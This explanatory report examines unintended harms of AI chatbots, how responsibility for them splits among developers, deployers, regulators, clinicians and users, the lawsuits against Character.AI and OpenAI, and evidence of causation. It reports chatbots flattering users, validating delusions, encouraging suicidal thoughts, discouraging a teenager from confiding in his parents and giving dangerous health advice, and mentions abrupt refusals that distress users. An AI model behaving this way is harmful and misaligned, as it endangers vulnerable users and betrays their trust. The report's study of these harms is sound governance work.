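# Governing the side effects of AI chatbots: what researchers, developers, policymakers and users each do

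## What chatbot side effects are and who can act on them

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The best known, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants that people use for any task, from fixing a spreadsheet to deciding whether to leave a marriage. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer an ongoing relationship or role-play.

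A side effect of a chatbot is an unintended harm to a user, or to people around the user, from ordinary use. Most conversations with chatbots appear to do no harm, but some users find it hard to cope without the chatbot, grow more certain of a delusion, or get a poor answer during a crisis.

Even a rare side effect can affect many people. OpenAI says ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure DoNews relayed from Bloomberg in December 2026 (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Among more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

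Counting messages instead of people gives a smaller share. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. But ChatGPT receives billions of prompts a day, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), so 1.9% would still be tens of millions of messages a day.

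### What the definition leaves out

Chatbot side effects happen to people who aren't trying to misuse the chatbot, unlike someone who tricks it into explaining how to build a weapon. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) is about these "everyday users with no malicious intent". Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, focus on cases where nobody has attacked the model or got around its safeguards, but its replies still leave a distressed person worse off. Defences that look for hostile users will miss these cases.

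A factual error is a defect in an answer that often harms nobody, but it can have side effects. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, recount how Air Canada had to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. That side effect was unusually clear-cut because there was an identifiable false statement and a specific sum to repay. Many side effects involve no invented fact. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and found that the risk of a distorted view of reality came mostly from replies that endorsed what the user already believed or expressed confidence about things nobody could know.

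Some unwelcome effects are not side effects. If a chatbot declines to write a student's essay because its developer intended it to, the student's annoyance doesn't count. Neither does much of the annoyance about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users found it irritating rather than harmful, and worried more when flattery turned into unconditional agreement. But safeguards can cause harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research on the distress that abrupt refusals cause.

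Users' approval is also a poor guide to whether a reply is safe. Sharma's team found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations the researchers had flagged as risky.

### Three invented cases

A man tells an assistant that his neighbours are signalling to each other about him with their porch lights. The assistant praises his eye for patterns and offers to help him keep a log. He keeps the log, stops sleeping and ends up shouting at the neighbours. This is a side effect by any definition, because he was using the product normally, nobody at the company wanted this outcome, and both he and the neighbours are worse off. If he had closed the app and forgotten about it, the same reply would have been a hazard that harmed no one. Sharma and colleagues measure hazard and harm separately. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations,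 and signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%. The second figure includes moderate cases, and they consider it a lower bound.

In the next case, a woman types at three in the morning that she can't see a reason to go on. The chatbot replies warmly and asks about her day, but it doesn't give a helpline number or suggest that she call anyone. Any harm comes from what the reply leaves out and depends on what she would have done with the number, which nobody may ever find out. It seems sensible to record the omission as a failure even if she comes through the night unhurt, much as some definitions of an AI incident include near misses.

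Her case also shows what "unintended" means. If the company had cut back its helpline messages because users found them cold, the omission would have been deliberate but the harm would not. Unintended harm can still be foreseeable, as Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* about features that keep people talking, such as validation by default and constant availability.

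The hardest case is a lonely student who talks to a companion chatbot every evening and, after some months, prefers it to friends. The attachment is an intended effect, since companion chatbots are meant to create it. The changed preference isn't necessarily a harm. Sharma's group make a similar point about lost skills: a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not worse off in any way that matters to their framework. There is a side effect, however, if the student's friendships deteriorate or an outage makes the student panic.

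It also depends on what support the student would have had otherwise. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 adults living in the US who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support, such as the hours when no therapist was available. A transcript alone can't show whether the student has lost support or found a substitute for support they never had.

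### The main kinds

Researchers divide up the harms in different ways, and the evidence that chatbots cause them is much stronger for some than for others. The main kinds are these:

- Emotional dependence is an intense need for the chatbot; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 1.8 million people at ChatGPT's current size.
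- Replies can reinforce delusions, for instance by confirming that a user is under surveillance or has a divine mission.
- In a crisis, a reply may encourage self-harm or fail to direct the person to help.
- Chatbot use can crowd out human contact, even when people use the chatbot mainly for work: in an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users, Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness compared with a single day without them.
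- Users can hand over their own judgement, down to sending romantic messages that a chatbot wrote word for word, which some later regret.
- Overreliance can erode mental skills, an effect that *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls "cognitive deskilling".
- A relationship with a companion chatbot can leave the user feeling neglected, helpless or less self-confident, all of which appear in the taxonomy of *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026).
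- Users grieve when a company alters or withdraws a companion they are attached to, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes.
- Bad advice on health, money or law can hurt the person who follows it.

### Why these harms are hard to see

Many of these harms build up slowly. Most of the people in Vecchione's study started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One noticed only when a conversation proved oddly upsetting: "I don't think I actually realized it was happening." Chia and colleagues note that tests that examine one reply at a time miss this cumulative harm, and Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that keyword filters miss it too. In the Claude conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, users usually escalated, building on each confirmation to reach a larger claim.

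They are also private. People often confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden someone they know or be judged by them, so their friends may hear nothing about it. The company may not hear either, because a person who acts on bad advice and regrets it has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The problems that do become known tend to be reported by users themselves. Zhu's team studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about AI harm and chatbot addiction, and they describe such forums as an early warning of problems that companies and regulators have yet to acknowledge. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relies on 185 accounts from people who chose to come forward, because no surveillance data existed. Reports like these can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is.

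### The layers of a deployed chatbot

People often say "the model" when they mean the whole product. Stanley and Lettie, of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, point out that the language model is only one part of a chatbot. They trace a message through six phases, from processing the user's input to presenting the answer, with possible checks by software or a person in between. Separating three layers is enough to work out who can fix what.

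The model itself is at the bottom. Its broad tendencies, such as how likely its replies are to agree with the user, come largely from training, which has traditionally drawn on people's ratings of replies. The developer, the company that trains the model, can change these tendencies for everyone. A deployer, the company or institution that offers the chatbot to users, can usually adjust another company's model only as far as the developer permits, unless the developer has published the model for others to modify.

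The model runs inside a system that the user mostly can't see. This system includes hidden instructions that accompany every message, filters that check what goes in and comes out, a memory of earlier conversations, and a router that picks which of several models will answer. The deployer controls most of this. For ChatGPT, the developer and deployer are the same company.

The top layer is the surface, which consists of a text box or voice, the character's name and face, warnings and break reminders. The deployer designs it, and the user can change a few settings, such as turning memory off.

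The upper layers can change behaviour a good deal. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their public chat pages and through the API, the programming interface that outside software uses to reach a model. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions and varying other settings did not reliably close the gap. As outsiders, the researchers could not confirm that the same version of a model was answering in both places.

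The differences can be far larger for side effects. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often on the chat page as through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the chat page than through the API, but the overall difference was smaller.

A chatbot's safety advice can also depend on whether the user types or speaks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots the same account of an injury after a fight, 30 times each by text and 30 by voice. By text, every reply told the user to get medical care. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times, a drop that a company testing only text would have missed. Spoken replies were mostly shorter, but GPT's were about as long as its written ones, so length can't fully explain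 the difference. The study covered only one scenario and measured advice, not what injured people go on to do.

### What each actor can see and change

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training methods, test results, and conversations on their own products | The model, plus the other layers where they run the service themselves |
| Deployers | Conversations and usage patterns on their own service | Instructions, filters, memory, surface, and which model to use |
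| Researchers and auditors | Replies to their own test messages, volunteers' transcripts, surveys, and whatever companies share | Nothing in the product directly; they can publish findings and recommend fixes |
| Policymakers and regulators | Complaints, public evidence, and what the law lets them demand | The duties of companies and the penalties for breaking them |
| Clinicians | A patient's condition, and what the patient tells them about chatbot use | Treatment, and the advice they give patients and families |
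| Users and families | Users see their own chats and how their lives are going; families see behaviour at home, but seldom the chats | How much they use a chatbot, its settings, whether to report a problem or leave |

The people who can change a chatbot mostly see text, and those who see its effects on someone's life can do very little to change it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations, but privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a person over months. Vecchione's team went back to participants during a six-month study, but only eight of the 18 gave a final interview. A sister may notice that someone has stopped sleeping but not know that a chatbot is involved.

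Information about a side effect sometimes reaches the people who can act on it. In April 2025 users complained that a ChatGPT update had made it excessively validating, and OpenAI withdrew the update. That was a comparatively easy case, because many people noticed the same change at once and one company controlled both the model and the app. When a companion app runs on another company's model, the app's owner may have the conversations but no way to retrain the model, and the developer who could retrain it may never see them.

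## Deciding who is responsible for which harm

When one company trains a model and another runs the app, each can blame the other for what happens to a user. Five questions help settle such disputes: who caused the harm, who could foresee it, who could have prevented it most cheaply, who profits from the product, and who can pay.

Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, and many of the people harmed were already ill, isolated or in crisis. But the chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause. If it talks a depressed man out of calling his sister, it can be one cause of the harm that follows, even though it didn't cause his depression.

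A company can foresee a kind of harm without knowing who will suffer it. For example, it can't tell which users will become delusional, but once it has seen a pattern of such cases in its own logs or in published research, it can expect more.

To decide whether someone should have prevented a harm, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Skipping a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In an invented example, a chatbot fault seriously injures one user in ten million each year, at a loss of $10 million per injury. For a single user, the expected loss is one dollar a year, which is too little to justify spending an evening studying the settings. For a service with 1.2 billion users, the same fault causes 120 injuries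 and a loss of $1.2 billion a year, so the company should repair it if the repair costs less than that. This difference in scale is the best reason to make companies do most of the work of prevention.

Profit and ability to pay are weaker grounds for blame, but they matter for compensation. It seems fair that whoever profits from a risk should bear the losses, and people who are harmed can't collect compensation from someone with no money.

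### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is also hard to assign within a single organisation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held officials responsible so far as their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses every member.

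Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, examined the problem in computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and a slow response to complaints all contributed, so no single engineer's mistake explains the deaths. Nissenbaum described three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Her remedies included explicit standards of care and strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm from its defective product even without proof that it was careless.

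In chatbot companies too, different people may collect the ratings used in training, set targets for keeping users, write the hidden instructions and approve a release. The resulting model may flatter people in distress even if none of them wanted it to. It helps to assign each task before anything goes wrong. The five questions suggest roughly the following division. Whoever "leads" a task is accountable if nobody does it.

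| Task | Developer | Deployer | Researchers and auditors | Policymakers and regulators | Clinicians | Users and families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to handle distress and delusions safely | Leads | Passes on failures it sees | Look for weaknesses | Set minimum duties | Advise on good replies | Report bad replies |
| Keep children out of products meant for adults | Sets terms for deployers and checks them | Leads | Test the age checks | Set age rules | Ask young patients what they use | Parents use the controls on offer |
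| Test before release | Leads for the model | Leads for the finished product | Repeat the tests | Can demand results | Help to judge replies | No duty |
| Look for harm after release | Leads for faults in the model | Leads for its own service | Study volunteers and shared data | Can demand data | Notice it in patients | Report it |
| Respond to a user in crisis | Builds safe default replies | Leads | No duty | Support crisis services | Treat the person | Get help if they can |
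| Compensate victims | Pays for faults in the model | Pays for faults in the service | Give evidence | Write the rules on liability | Give evidence | Bring claims |

Nora, an invented 15-year-old, signs up for a companion app with a false birth year. A small company runs the app on a large developer's model. Every night for three months, she talks to a character that agrees that her friends don't deserve her. In two messages, she mentions hurting herself. The app's filter flags both, but nobody at the company has decided what to do with flagged messages. Her father sees that she is tired and assumes exams are the cause. Then she injures herself and spends a week in hospital.

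The app's owner bears the largest share of the responsibility. Nora lied about her age, but teenagers do that often enough that any app should expect it. The two flagged messages matter more than her lie because they gave the owner specific warning of the harm and an easy chance to respond.

The developer's share of responsibility depends on facts outsiders can't easily get. Knowing that its model tends to side with users against their friends in long conversations would increase its share, because only the developer could fix that fault at the source. Its share would be smaller if the app's owner had written hidden instructions to make the character possessive. A contract that bans under-18s would reduce the developer's share only if it had some reason to think the owner was enforcing the ban.

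Her father could have asked more questions, but he saw that she was tired and did not see the messages. He would be more responsible if the app had sent him an alert and he had ignored it. The hospital's psychiatrist had no part in the injury but is well placed to find out that a chatbot was involved and to report it.

### Do developers owe users loyalty?

Responsibility in Nora's case depends on what each company knew, so a company could benefit from not looking for harms. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers have a duty to look because they are fiduciaries for their users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put that person's interests first.

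Lange's argument begins with three features of long-term chatbot use. Developers have continuing control over things that affect users' mental health, time and decisions. Users can't protect themselves adequately, because they can't inspect the training data or the company's tests. They also come to rely on the system as they share more of their lives with it. Lange accepts that such power isn't enough to make developers fiduciaries, since employers have a good deal of it over employees and aren't fiduciaries. The deciding premise is that the developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on this. In Lange's view, a company makes that undertaking by designing an assistant that expresses attentiveness and concern, regardless of its terms of service.

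The argument depends mostly on that premise, which is open to dispute. A hotel receptionist is attentive too, and guests don't usually take this as a promise to put their interests before the hotel's. Lange answers that an undertaking is stronger when a product is for companionship or sensitive advice, when it invites people to disclose a lot, and when they use it for a long time. This is persuasive for companion chatbots. But Lange also applies it to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months with custom instructions, which would make the largest AI companies fiduciaries to a great many users.

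Four duties follow:

- Loyalty forbids a developer to put its interest in keeping users engaged above the users' own interests.
- Care requires competent decisions and enough knowledge to make them.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which a developer may change a product that people have come to rely on.
- Candour requires it to tell users about important changes, in time for them to decide whether to stay.

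When one party develops a model and another deploys it, each is responsible for the decisions it controls. The operator of Nora's app would owe her a response to the flagged messages, and the model's developer would owe her loyalty when setting the training goals.

Lange derives an "obligation to know" from the duty of care. By comparing many users' conversations, a developer could find patterns of slow harm that the users miss. A developer that could detect such a pattern and doesn't try is in breach, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. Lange therefore asks for monitoring of whole user populations, thresholds that pick up gradual change as well as emergencies, written plans for what to do next, and independent review.

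One objection is that this is paternalistic. Some adults want a companion that takes their side, and they may not want its maker to decide that it is bad for them. Lange largely accommodates this objection. If a developer makes its assistant challenge users more often, Lange says the change breaches good faith if it imposes the developer's idea of a good life on users who signed up for something else. This holds even if the developer announces the change, loses engagement because of it and honestly believes it will help users. Lange permits changes made to obey the law or to protect minors and other people.

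But this creates a conflict between the duties. If monitoring shows that an affectionate character is making some users dependent, the duty of care seems to require changing the character, while the duty of good faith seems to restrict such changes. Which duty takes priority depends on whether the dependence is a harm or a preference. Lange concedes that the developer has to judge this and proposes that outsiders review the judgement. That is sensible, but the reviewers will also have to decide whether the dependence is a harm.

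The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to a similar proposal for online platforms, partly because directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Lange replies that a company can still make a profit so long as it doesn't subordinate users' interests to its own. If it can't remove a conflict, it has to keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. Lange argues that engagement is so closely tied to what companies train assistants to do that the two are hard to separate with current methods, so under this rule companies might have to stop using such training for some commercial products.

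Monitoring also costs money and intrudes on people who confide in a chatbot because they expect privacy. Lange admits that the obligation to know gives developers more power over users. Designing a system to protect privacy legitimately limits this obligation, but designing it to keep the developer ignorant violates it. The same design could serve either purpose, so the judgement depends on the company's reasons, which are easy to disguise. Lange proposes that reviewers with no commercial ties examine the company's records and cost estimates, with authority to publish what they find. The argument is about how companies should organise themselves and doesn't offer individual users a legal remedy. Families seeking compensation have turned to more familiar kinds of lawsuit.

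### What courts have decided so far

Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

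In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway held that it was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to exclude indecent content. The ruling gives plaintiffs a reason to challenge a chatbot's design and not just its words. But the distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its words depend partly on how the company trained it.

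The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the whole case. Conway agreed that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

Google was less directly involved. Character.AI's technology began at Google, which later licensed it, rehired key engineers and provided cloud services, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the product and supplied Character.AI with essential computing power. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer and for aiding and abetting.

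She also indicated limits to such liability. Google wouldn't be liable merely because Character.AI had used technology similar to something Google had made public, and a supplier of routine services doesn't normally aid and abet a customer's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting also requires actual knowledge, and Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of its models to show this. A company's ignorance can therefore protect it from this kind of liability, which Lange's obligation to know is meant to prevent.

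Garcia's only claim to fail was the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the new technology and the heartbreaking facts confused the judge. He also regards sycophancy as inherent in current generative AI. If he is right, a company could argue that sycophancy is a limit of the technology and not a defect in its product. That argument is weaker when the company has a less sycophantic version available, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 update.

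The courts never tested these points at trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, which included claims of negligence, wrongful death and product liability. Fortune (2026) reported that they disclosed no details and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jones dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026, so finalising the deal seems to have taken much longer.

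Settlements with families don't stop governments from suing. Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the agreement became public. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had led children to self-harm. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state.

The leading case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If they can prove that, it will be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm.

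OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and blamed the death partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That defence seems hard to apply to a teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide, since OpenAI had written rules and built filters for such conversations. The repeated advice to seek help is a better argument, because it bears on whether the product was defective and on what caused the death.

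*Raine* is now one of 12 similar cases coordinated before one San Francisco judge as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Coordination does not decide who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the cases. Five of the eight are wrongful death claims, over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of those five also accuse OpenAI of violating California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a statute can itself count as negligence, so these plaintiffs could find negligence easier to prove, but they would need to show that a law about deliberate acts covers a chatbot's replies.

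A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it or pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg found too little overlap between the federal and state cases, partly because the alleged harms differ. The decision is about which courts should hear the claims, and leaves open whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. Unlike most of the other cases, this one also raises the question of what a company owes to someone who never used its chatbot.

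### Negligence, a duty of care and strict liability

To win a negligence case, Nora's family would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that this failure caused her injury and that she suffered a loss. Courts can recognise a duty of care without new legislation. In *Garcia* the defendants denied having any special relationship with Sewell, but Conway held that his mother had sufficiently alleged a duty.

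In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require chatbot companies to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, evaluate their products for dangers to minors, and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires companies to test for such harms, and the group argues that they can quietly abandon voluntary promises. It says that AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

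The strongest reason for a statutory duty is that it can make a company test its product before anyone is hurt, while an ordinary negligence case starts only afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of ChatGPT for Teens, which the non-profit Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. In conversations about suicide, disordered eating and impaired reality, the product failed to reliably direct teenagers to a helpline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a legal duty would probably have made OpenAI find and fix this before release. OpenAI would plausibly have found the problem, since outsiders did, but whether it would have fixed it depends on how strictly the duty is enforced.

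A duty limited to minors would also miss many known cases. Three of the five people in the wrongful death claims against OpenAI were adults, as are most people who use chatbots at work.

Under strict liability, Nora's family would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. This helps with the problem of many hands, because the family needn't find out which team made the mistake. Proving a defect can still be difficult. In many American states, plaintiffs who claim that a design was defective have to show that a safer one was feasible, which can require much of the same evidence as proving negligence.

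The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in helping claimants. Member states must pass national laws under it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by their own later updates and can't exclude liability in their terms of service.

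The directive covers physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed depressive illness could qualify, but loneliness or a lost friendship probably would not. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses from bad advice. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so European courts may have to separate a defective chatbot from harmful words, as Conway had to.

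Under strict liability, a company has to pay for injuries regardless of how careful it was, so it might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, even with people who have nobody else to turn to. A negligence standard better protects a company that takes reasonable risks to help these users. For companion chatbots aimed at teenagers, the case for strict liability seems stronger, because the company chose both the audience and the kind of relationship.

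### When the company cannot pay

All these rules assume that the company can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Its chief executive also cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

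A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, though states can usually keep enforcing their laws. Injured people become creditors, but secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first. Families with unpaid injury claims share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

The valuable parts of a bankrupt business can go to someone else. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would generally mean that people with old claims have to seek money from the sale proceeds, not from the buyers. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to go bankrupt so that Disney could acquire technology without the legal problems. If that is right,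 the bankruptcy was partly a way to separate the technology from liability for its past use.

The other main bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the backer be named, and it turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

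Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's sale of user chats. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors’ accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The states wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data, and to make the buyer keep the safeguards that state laws require.

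They have won part of this. Character.AI named the winning bidders on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs would get the app, the brand and the models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, but no accounts or data of users under 18. Disney would get its licence and some other assets for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

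Removing the accounts may not remove what the models learned from them. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. That remedy would protect children's privacy, but it would also destroy an asset whose sale could help compensate injured children.

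There may be little money to share in any case. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than the debts Character.AI reported when it filed, even before legal fees and other bankruptcy costs. The company still faces private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, as well as state investigations. In its announcement, it describes the sale as a success for "all of our stakeholders" but does not say what these families will receive.

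When one defendant is bankrupt, a solvent co-defendant can greatly increase what the plaintiff recovers. Suppose a jury awards Nora $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the app's owner, 30% to the model's developer and 10% to Nora herself. If the owner is bankrupt and pays nothing, and the developer owes only its own share, she gets $3 million. Under a rule of joint liability, the developer would have to pay her $9 million and try to recover $6 million from the owner's estate. States differ on which rule applies, and Florida, where Garcia sued, mostly limits each defendant to its own share.

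Joint liability would give developers a reason to check who uses their models, but it might also make them refuse small deployers. Legislators could instead require companion chatbot companies to carry insurance, as drivers must, so that money for compensation is in place before anyone is hurt. The EU directive also allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up schemes that compensate injured people when the responsible company is insolvent.

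## Establishing which harms a chatbot causes

A court has to decide whether a chatbot harmed one particular person, while researchers study what chatbots do to people in general. Researchers can compare thousands of users, follow them for months or alter a chatbot to see what changes. But both courts and researchers have trouble separating a chatbot's effects from existing problems, because many of the people who come to harm were already lonely or unwell when they started using it.

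Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day are lonelier than people who rarely use one. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Or something else, such as losing a job, may have left them with fewer people to talk to and more time online. The survey results would be the same in each case.

Several kinds of evidence help to show whether chatbots cause a harm such as loneliness. If they do, people who use them more should generally be lonelier, though lonelier people may also choose to use them more. The chatbot use should also come before the loneliness, because a cause precedes its effect. Random assignment provides the strongest evidence. If researchers decide by lottery who gets which chatbot, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.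 Researchers can also check whether people recover when they stop using chatbots, preferably by choosing at random who stops.

### Press reports, case reports and patient records

Much of what the public knows about severe harm comes from the news. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about 36 separate cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 reports whose severity they could classify. These figures appear to count articles, since there were only 36 cases, so a death that several newspapers covered would count several times. One of the 61 reports relied on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. Like users' own accounts, press reports can't show how common a harm is.

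Clinicians can add a medical history, which often makes the cause harder to identify. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. She had spent two sleepless nights talking to a chatbot that told her "you're not crazy", but she also had a history of depression and anxiety and was using stimulants. Her symptoms later returned when she had stopped her medication and was still using the chatbot, so either could explain the relapse.

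The cause is much clearer in another of their cases. A 60-year-old man followed a chatbot's misinformation and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him and caused paranoia and hallucinations. He had no reported psychiatric history, and bromide is toxic regardless of a person's mental state. Most psychiatric cases are less clear. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

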